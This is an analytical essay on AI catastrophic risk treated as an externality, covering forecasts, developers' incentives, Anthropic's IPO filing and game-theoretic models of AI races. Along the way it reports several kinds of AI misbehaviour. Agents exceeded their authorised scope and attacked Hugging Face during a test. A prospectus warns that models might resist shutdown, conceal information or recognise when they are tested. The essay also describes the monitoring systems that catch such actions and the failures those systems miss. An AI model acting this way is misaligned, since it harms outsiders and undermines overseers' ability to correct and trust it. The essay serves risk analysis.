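AI systems do what people ask most of the time, but they now make so many decisions that even a very low failure rate can produce many failures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August, and analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. A method that kept agents within their limits 99.999 percent of the time would still fail 10,000 times in a billion decisions. Most of these failures would be trivial, but the developer could not control which ones were serious.

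Anthropic doesn't seem to rely on alignment alone. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people look at about 50 of those. Having these systems is much better than not having them, though a blocked action was not necessarily dangerous. The counts also don't include how many bad actions the monitors missed, which is the number an outsider would most like to know.

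OpenAI wants to build AI that can improve itself, but it acknowledges in its report that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" there. It adds that progress in alignment may not keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. These admissions are worth taking seriously because they run against OpenAI's commercial interest. Monitoring, the safety method with the best record so far, might therefore weaken just as people come to depend on it more.

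In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, The Wall Street Journal reported. This is direct evidence that OpenAI's alignment methods fell short on one of its newest models. It is also evidence that testing works, since OpenAI found the problem before its customers did. But testers only catch the problems they look for, and the attack on Hugging Face began during a test.

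The most hopeful evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an alignment problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked without human help and did far better than human researchers. Their methods achieved nearly perfect scores on small open-source models, but the best one produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its commercial Claude Sonnet model. This account comes from gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated article based on a single news report, so the details need some caution.

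There could still be a small benefit even though the result is not statistically significant, and a first attempt is a poor guide to what such systems may achieve in a few years. If automated researchers keep improving, alignment work could become much cheaper and faster. But the experiment also shows why success in the laboratory is not enough. The dangerous models will be larger and more capable than the ones researchers test their methods on, so a method that works only on small models will not make the dangerous ones safe.

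Companies also publish formal assessments of the risk their models pose, and METR's reviews of two Anthropic reports were mixed. In March 2026, METR judged that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Two months later, METR found that the evidence in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI took it over completely.

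Later evidence supported that complaint. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving twice as fast as before. The two comparisons differ slightly, since Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, and METR compared the models' rate of improvement with their past rate. Still, a risk assessment that depends on the pace of progress can go out of date within a few months.

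OpenAI's own statement and the Astra tests both support the second premise, though none of this shows that alignment is impossible. The resulting danger is much harder to estimate, because a system can exceed its limits many times without causing a catastrophe.

### Putting a probability on catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey on this risk, polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

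In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked people to debate their forecasts in a tournament. Participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2 percent.

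Heads of AI companies tend to be less precise. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", without saying what would count or by when. His co-founder Jack Clark was more specific in May 2026, giving a 60 percent chance that an AI system capable of building its own successor would exist by the end of 2028 (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). Clark's forecast is about capability, so someone could accept it and still expect everything to turn out well.

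Cunningham and colleagues also cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No end date | 5% |
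| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 2% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Jack Clark, 2026 | AI exists that could build its own successor | By end of 2028 | 60% |
| Experts, 2025 | Growth of effective compute triples | By 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | The same | By 2029 | 8% |

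Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they measure different things. Amodei's "really badly" might include a dictatorship that kills nobody, which would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. Only the first four rows are about bad outcomes, and only the tournament's two rows give both a clear event and a deadline.

The answers also depend on the question's wording. Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by a failure to control AI, and the group's median answer was 10 percent. This event is narrower than the one in the table, so it cannot be more likely, yet respondents gave it twice the probability. Presumably the mention of losing control made them imagine a vivid scenario. If one phrase can double the answer, the respondents had no firm estimate to report.

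Other problems depend on who is answering. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about it. Heads of AI companies benefit from sounding responsible and from making their products sound powerful. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check their forecasts for 2100.

Recent forecasts of AI progress also inspire little confidence. According to thezvi, METR's own researchers had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about 2 times. This is some reason to suspect that forecasters underestimate the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't justify multiplying their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by the same amount, because faster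 progress might also bring better defences.

Instead of offering a percentage, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the premise that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He made this argument in the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. If he is right, the most extreme scenarios would require another kind of AI, which would leave more time to prepare. His argument is a good reason to doubt predictions that they will happen soon. It is less reassuring about systems that fall short of human intelligence in general but are very good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not need to be as intelligent as people in every way.

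None of these numbers is a measured frequency, because there has never been an AI catastrophe. That absence is only weak evidence that the annual risk is near zero rather than 10 percent. ChatGPT has been public for about four years, and if the chance of catastrophe had been 10 percent a year throughout, there would still have been about a two in three chance of reaching today without one. The years so far also involved only models weaker than the ones companies are now building.

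The argument would fail if the risk were certainly negligible, but uncertainty alone does not defeat it, because even a small probability of extinction can mean many expected deaths. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of about 0.4 percent, one of the lowest figures any large group has offered. In a population of eight billion, that is about 30 million expected deaths. A sceptic can fairly object that 0.4 percent was hardly more than a guess, and that multiplying a guess by an enormous number makes almost anything look urgent. The true probability could be higher, or it could be a thousand times lower, in which case the expected toll would still be about 30,000 people.

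The estimates are also hard to use for pricing the risk, because the survey questions are about AI as a whole. A price should reflect the extra risk from one more model, or from developing it a month sooner. Similarly, at the soap factory, the relevant damage was from one more ton, not from all the soap ever made. A company may add very little to the total risk if a rival would have built the same model a few weeks later, or rather a lot if its discoveries help every rival go faster.

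## Do developers already bear enough of the risk to be careful?

A company that caused human extinction would kill its own staff and shareholders. The soap factory's owner may live upwind of his smoke, but an AI developer could not escape extinction, so a rational and well-informed one has every reason to avoid it. Cars and chemicals also harm outsiders, so AI is not unusual in that respect. On this view, the main difficulty is that nobody can foresee what AI will do after decades of widespread use. Developers who take too much risk do so out of ignorance, which research would remedy better than a tax.

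This objection is serious, partly because people can hold it without believing that AI is safe. It is easiest to test by imagining a single developer with no rivals, because competition can push even a frightened company into taking risks.

### One company's share of the loss

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a project adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 8.2 million expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $82 trillion. The $10 million figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would spend $10 million to prevent one expected death.

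The company behind the project is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 staff. A 0.1 percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1 billion, and the five expected deaths among its staff add $50 million. The company therefore bears $1.05 billion of the $82 trillion expected loss, or about $1 in every $78,000.

Whether $1.05 billion is enough to make the company careful depends on what it stands to gain. If the project would earn it $10 billion, it would go ahead, and would refuse only if the added risk were more than about 1 percent. If it had to count everybody's lives, and the project benefited no one else, it would refuse any risk above about 1 in 8 million. The objection is right about very large risks, since no sane company would accept a one in ten chance of destroying itself for $10 billion. But between 1 in 8 million and 1 in 100, the company would find many risks worth taking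 that are terrible for everyone else.

The same is true of precautions. A safety measure that halved the 0.1 percent risk would be worth $41 trillion to the world and $525 million to the company. If it cost $1 billion, the company would not buy it.

Ten million dollars is high as a worldwide figure, because people in poor countries cannot pay as much to avoid a risk. Lower values still leave a gap, though a smaller one.

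| Value of a life | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the company | Harm for each $1 the company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $82 trillion | $1.05 billion | $78,000 |
| $1 million | $8.2 trillion | $1.005 billion | $8,200 |
| $100,000 | $820 billion | $1.0005 billion | $820 |

Even in the last row, the harm is 82 times the company's $10 billion gain. Counting people not yet born would push the ratio back up.

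The imaginary company is similar to Anthropic, which had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026 (thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). Using the larger figure and $10 million a life, the company would bear about $1 in every $44,000 of the harm.

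Extinction is also the case that best supports the objection, because it is the one disaster developers are certain to share. An engineered pathogen could kill a million people without killing any of the developer's employees, and an attack on a distant power grid might do the developer no harm except to its reputation.

### Founders who care about strangers

The example so far assumes that the company cares only about its own money and staff. Suppose its founders also value a stranger's life at $10,000, a thousandth of the full $10 million. They would then count the 8.2 million expected deaths as an $82 billion loss and turn down the $10 billion project. Even a weight of 1 in 9,000 would be enough. A little altruism restrains the company far more than the fear of death does, so developers' concern for others is a better reason to trust them to be careful than their self-preservation.

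But concern for others rarely grows in proportion to their number. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who is deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is the dangerous one. This person values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times as much as their own career. To them, avoiding a 1 percent risk is therefore worth less than a tenth of their career, and they would lose more than that by calling off the project. So they deploy the model, even though they know the risk and sincerely dislike it.

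The same kind of concern would not stop the imaginary project either. If the company had seven founders who each had $20 billion at stake and valued humanity's future at ten times that amount, a 0.1 percent risk would count as a $200 million loss to each of them. Their combined $1.4 billion and the company's own $1.05 billion add up to $2.45 billion, well below $10 billion.

Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's main author, gives other reasons why ordinary people might accept such a risk. The disaster may be decades away, while the benefits of using the system are immediate. Many people say they don't care about humanity's long-run survival for its own sake. Customers face the same temptation as developers. In one of her examples, a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000 believes that relying on such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, but their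 own contribution is tiny and they would save $9,900.

These are thought experiments, so they show only that a caring and well-informed person could take the risk, not how often people do. AI Impacts also points out that someone who expects others to go ahead anyway has even less reason to hold back. This matters more once the developer has rivals.

Anthropic has tried to build concern for outsiders into its corporate governance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. But the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and thezvi reads the rules as letting founders and employees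 together overrule the trust.

This is better than having no such duty, but "balance" leaves open how much weight strangers should get. A board would reject the $10 billion project if it counted their lives at a thousandth of their full value and approve it if it counted them at a hundred-thousandth, and in either case it could say it had balanced the interests.

### What shareholders can lose

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage their company does. This matters when a disaster costs more than the company is worth and courts still function afterwards, but not in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

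Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $50 billion from a project that has a 2 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 billion, twice the gain. But shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $20 billion and the project leaves them $30 billion better off on average. They can therefore approve it even if they judge the odds correctly.

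An opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams argues that the state grants companies limited liability on the assumption that somebody insures against, regulates or compensates for the harm they do. Compensation is impossible after a catastrophe, so the author wants Congress to require any frontier developer to get a licence before selling shares to the public. The diagnosis is sound, but limited liability also lets people invest in a factory or a vaccine company without risking their homes, so abolishing it would also do a lot of harm.

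Investors could refuse to fund a dangerous company, but fear of extinction gives them no reason to, so the stock market may not make developers more careful about that risk. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and its bonds perform identically if everyone dies, and the same is true of any other investment. Even the $1 billion in the worked example may therefore have little effect on the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17 percent higher on the first day (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). These prices are almost no evidence of whether investors thought extinction likely.

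Disasters short of extinction are different because funds that own shares in every large company would lose money on their other holdings. *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) includes one estimate that index-tracking funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds have some reason to want caution, though the founders can outvote them.

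### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus listing what could go wrong. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in late September. According to CNA's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. The company described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff.

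According to thezvi, Anthropic had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, against roughly $800 billion of commitments to pay for computing. The company could afford far more safety research, but the draft treats safety as one of several uses of money, and investors would naturally ask what return each one earns.

Anthropic also says in the draft that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. The market should do so to some extent, because customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions, and a model that stays within its limits is also safer for outsiders. But customers have less reason to pay extra for a model that won't break into other people's computers.

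The public version, which Anthropic filed on 26 October, has 93 pages of risk factors. Most describe harm to the world as a possible cause of harm to the company. If models developed faster than safety measures, for example, the resulting incidents "could adversely affect our business" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers little of the risk to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus for the public. The omission is understandable, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but the filing is still a useful guide to which harms reach the company's accounts, and how.

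Developers do bear some of the risk of an accident. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation for the whole industry. This supports the objection that developers already have enough reason to be careful, because every developer would want to avoid that outcome. But it also means that a developer's competitors would bear some of the consequences of its accident.

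The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), and the listed risks come without probabilities. Reporters called these the wildest risk factors in history, while thezvi thinks Anthropic played the danger down. Both descriptions seem fair, because the language is extraordinary for a prospectus but milder than what the company's own people say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

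### Ignorance that the developer chooses

Anthropic's filing makes it hard to believe that developers would change course if only they understood the danger. The company acknowledges that AI research by its own models could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It is aware that it doesn't know how its future models will behave, and continuing anyway is a gamble in which most of what could be lost belongs to other people. Anthropic might argue that the benefits justify the gamble or that a less careful company would take its place, but neither argument depends on being unaware of the danger.

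An externality can also cause ignorance. Suppose the soap factory's owner doesn't know whether his storage tank is sound. There is a 10 percent chance that it is faulty, in which case it will explode and do $25,000 of damage to the neighbours and $10,000 to him. A new tank costs $5,000, and an inspection costs $1,000.

Without an inspection, replacing the tank isn't worthwhile for anyone, because the expected damage of $3,500 is less than the price of a new tank. An inspection lets the owner replace the tank only if it is faulty, which cuts the total expected cost to everyone from $3,500 to $500. That saves $3,000, so the inspection is worth its $1,000 price to the town as a whole. But the owner's share of the expected cost falls only from $1,000 to $500, so he doesn't order the inspection, and if the tank explodes he can truthfully say he didn't know it was faulty.

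If the explosion would do him only $2,000 of damage, he would not replace the tank even if he knew it was faulty, so the inspection would be worth nothing to him. It could even hurt him if a bad result embarrassed him or helped the neighbours in court. If he had to pay for all the damage, he would order the inspection and act on the result.

AI developers do run many inspections, and OpenAI was running one when its agents attacked Hugging Face. But there is little evidence on whether they run as many as they would if they bore the whole risk. Anthropic did not say in the draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research. It gave a figure of 6 percent of research computing power for one July week, but nobody knows what the right share would be. There is a firmer theoretical reason to expect too little safety research. What one company learns about how models misbehave also protects its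 competitors' customers and the public, none of whom pay for it. A developer would therefore tend to spend too little on general safety knowledge even if it paid for every accident it caused.

The objection is still partly right. Whoever sets a tax on a risk needs some idea of its size, which research can provide. There may also be some things no developer can find out. Anthropic warns in the draft that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show, and making the company pay for accidents would not by itself produce a better test. But research is compatible with making developers pay. If people exposed to a risk need to know how large it is, somebody has to fund the research, and a developer's failure to commission it is no reason to charge those people for it.

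### When the most optimistic developer decides

Ignorance causes a further problem when several developers can each go ahead alone, even if they all care about everyone equally. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who can each start a project that affects everybody. Each person estimates the project's value to the world and starts it if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the project is harmful, it will still go ahead if just one person overestimates its value by enough.

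Suppose the project's true value is −1, and developers' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking the project for a good one. The chance that at least one of n developers makes this mistake is about 1 − 0.84ⁿ, which rises quickly as n grows.

| Developers able to act alone | Chance that at least one starts the harmful project |
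|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

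The curse arises in the model without any self-interest, so making developers pay for the harm they cause would not remove it. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe expects to pay nothing. Charging developers in advance would help only if whoever set the charge estimated the risk better than the most optimistic developer.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer should consider that it may be the optimist. A company that wants to proceed while others hold back should ask what they may have seen that it missed. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, a lone developer should act on any estimate of a project's value above zero. With four developers, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, the size of a typical error. Bostrom and colleagues call the general rule a principle of conformity.

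The model probably overstates the problem for AI, because it treats developers' errors as independent. Frontier developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten developers would be no more likely than one to start the harmful project. But the model could also understate the problem, because it assumes that people are right on average, and those who choose to found AI companies may be more optimistic than most.

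Conformity would lead developers to turn down good projects, because if each needed the agreement of all the others, the most pessimistic one would decide. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. One of their own examples is hard to judge. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

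## Why would companies race toward a disaster that would hit them too?

Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War because he feared that Germany would get one first. AI developers often defend their work similarly, saying that if they stopped, someone less careful would carry on. Such rivalry can push a company to take a risk it would refuse if it had no rivals, even if it considers only its own losses.

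Several economists and philosophers have modelled such races. Their models have only a few players and invented payoffs, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, but they show which assumptions lead to a race. The researchers disagree on the basic question of whether a larger disaster would make the racers more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

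Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A disaster therefore affects all the teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The value of losing to a successful rival depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

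Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it on average, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if that team wins, but it would have won only half the time, so this lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team does the same, and both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

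With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so a team loses 0.002 from the same cut in safety instead of 0.005. The teams keep cutting until their safety falls to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. A team's precautions only matter if it wins, so it has less reason to take them when it has more rivals.

Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader knows exactly how many precautions it can take and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, because a higher level would let the runner-up overtake it by taking almost no precautions. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.

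| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | Chance of disaster if teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that dropping every precaution would help a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead, the two teams in the first row would take no risk as long as they knew nothing about capabilities. Adding teams can even reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

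The lower half of the table shows that halving the enmity reduces the danger in every row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects, shared discoveries and agreed aims.

### When the loss cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies might not hold back even if the disaster would be severe.

Suppose two companies, each worth $1 trillion, are both ready to release a very powerful AI system. Releasing it costs $10 billion. The system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case the first company to release it wins $100 billion and the other gets nothing. It has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys both companies, whichever released it.

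A company that releases the system first expects to gain $90 billion from the prize, lose $100 billion from the risk of disaster, and pay the $10 billion cost. That is a net loss of $20 billion, so it would prefer that nobody released anything. But if it waits and its rival releases the system, it still expects to lose the $100 billion and has no chance of the prize. Losing $20 billion is better than losing $100 billion, so it releases the system.

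| Loss to each player in a disaster | Releasing first | Letting the rival release | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$80 billion | $0 | $80 billion |
| $1 trillion | −$20 billion | −$100 billion | $80 billion |
| $10 trillion | −$920 billion | −$1 trillion | $80 billion |

No company could lose $10 trillion, but Tan's players are countries such as the United States and China. The last column never changes because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a player releases the system or lets its rival do it. The loss therefore cancels out of the decision, which Tan calls the cancellation effect.

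He calls the range of prizes for which players race even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, the region runs from about $11 billion, where going first begins to pay, to about $122 billion, where releasing the system would be worthwhile even without a rival. If the disaster would cost each player $10 trillion, the region extends to about $1.1 trillion. In this model, a worse disaster increases the players' expected losses without slowing the race.

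The result depends on both companies sharing the loss. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. If that were true of the two companies, a company that waited would lose nothing, and neither would accept an expected loss of $20 billion to go first.

Companies' beliefs about their rivals can make the race worse. Suppose a company thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 80 percent. Letting the rival go first then carries an expected loss of $200 billion instead of $100 billion, so the advantage of going first rises from $80 billion to $180 billion. With a $10 trillion disaster, the advantage would be more than $1 trillion. The more such a company fears a disaster, the more it wants to be the one to release the system. If both companies believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though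 at least one of them is wrong.

### Tan's two remedies

The first remedy is to make the company that releases an unsafe system pay an extra penalty. Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice the loss each company would suffer in a disaster, or $2 trillion in the example. A charge on the soap factory needs to cover only the damage to the neighbours, because the owner already considers his own losses. In this race, a company's own loss doesn't deter it, because it expects to face the same risk if its rival goes first. The penalty therefore has to cover both companies' losses.

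The multiple is two only because Tan counts two victims. If the rest of the world would also suffer, then by the same reasoning the penalty would have to equal everyone's combined losses, which no company could pay. Tan concedes that even the two-victim penalty is out of reach for the worst disasters, but a smaller one would still help. In the example, $800 billion would be enough to remove the advantage of going first. Both companies have to face the penalty, though, because if only one does, the other releases its system and the public is no safer.

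Nobody could collect a penalty after an existential disaster, so Tan wants companies to deposit the money before they release anything and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate.

The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the company that loses the race would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize for both companies to be as cautious as Tan thinks they should be. Going first would then bring in only slightly more than going second, and the difference would not cover the $10 billion cost of release unless the prize were very large.

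An exactly equal split would go too far. Each company would want the other to pay the $10 billion, so both might wait even if the system were perfectly safe and enormously useful. Tan thinks it is better to err toward delay, because the world can recover from it. That is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, but delay also does irreversible harm to people who die waiting for a medicine.

### More companies in the race

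Tan's race has only two players. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study what happens as the number of companies grows. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI.

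In the model, splitting a fixed total of researchers and chips among more companies shifts more of that total toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. A company can expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Beyond that level, companies still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner too.

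Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a disaster would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Her reasoning is much the same as Tan's, but she adds that an industry can drift into such a race simply because more companies join it.

The critical number of companies also affects which policies would work. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also makes disaster less likely, because companies spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes disaster more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make disaster more likely in an industry with only a few companies. Nobody has measured the critical number, so it is hard to say which case applies today.

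Reducing the number of companies would solve only part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons developers go too fast: they care less about the future than about the present, they ignore the danger to others, and they want to beat their rivals. If all the developers merged, only the third reason would disappear. The merged company would also have no competitors to keep its prices down, and it would have sole control of a very powerful technology.

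### When a larger disaster leads to restraint

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Tan's. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one reaches AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it has the better chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss from the extra risk.

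Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance of being first. The table shows a country's expected payoff for each combination of choices.

| Shared loss | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 |
| 40 points | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 |

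With a shared loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With a shared loss of 40, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and only 44 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it. It becomes stable when the shared loss reaches 24, the amount a country would otherwise gain by raising its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent when first place is worth 80 points more than second.

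A race remains possible even then. If one country expects the other to accelerate, it gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by holding back, so it accelerates. In this coordination game, both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

Restraint becomes easier when the countries can respond to each other over time. Suppose AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in any given round, and that if one country accelerates, the other notices and does the same from the next round on. The first country's head start then lasts only one round and is worth a tenth of 24, or 2.4 points. A shared loss of 10 is now more than enough to deter it from accelerating, leaving aside any profits made along the way. But this works only if each country can tell what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will need ways to verify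 that.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also starts with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does waiting make anyone safer?

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The table partly supports him. When the other country accelerates, a country gains 24 points by accelerating too, whether the shared loss is 10 or 40. The loss cancels out, as in Tan's example. It affects the choice only when the other country holds back, because only then can a country prevent the extra risk by holding back too.

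The disagreement is mainly about whether waiting reduces the danger. Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes a system safer. But when he compares releasing a system with waiting, he has the rival release its own at the same moment and with the same risk, so waiting gains no time for research.

Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and that a year of research would cut the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion from waiting and $20 billion from releasing now, so the player releases. If it would cost each player $10 trillion, the expected loss is $500 billion from waiting and $920 billion from releasing now, so the player waits, even though it gives up the whole prize. A larger disaster now leads to more caution.

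Tan accepts something close to this. He says that if a leader could be sure its rival was far behind, it would weigh the risks as though it had no competitor, but he expects the race to resume once the rival gets close.

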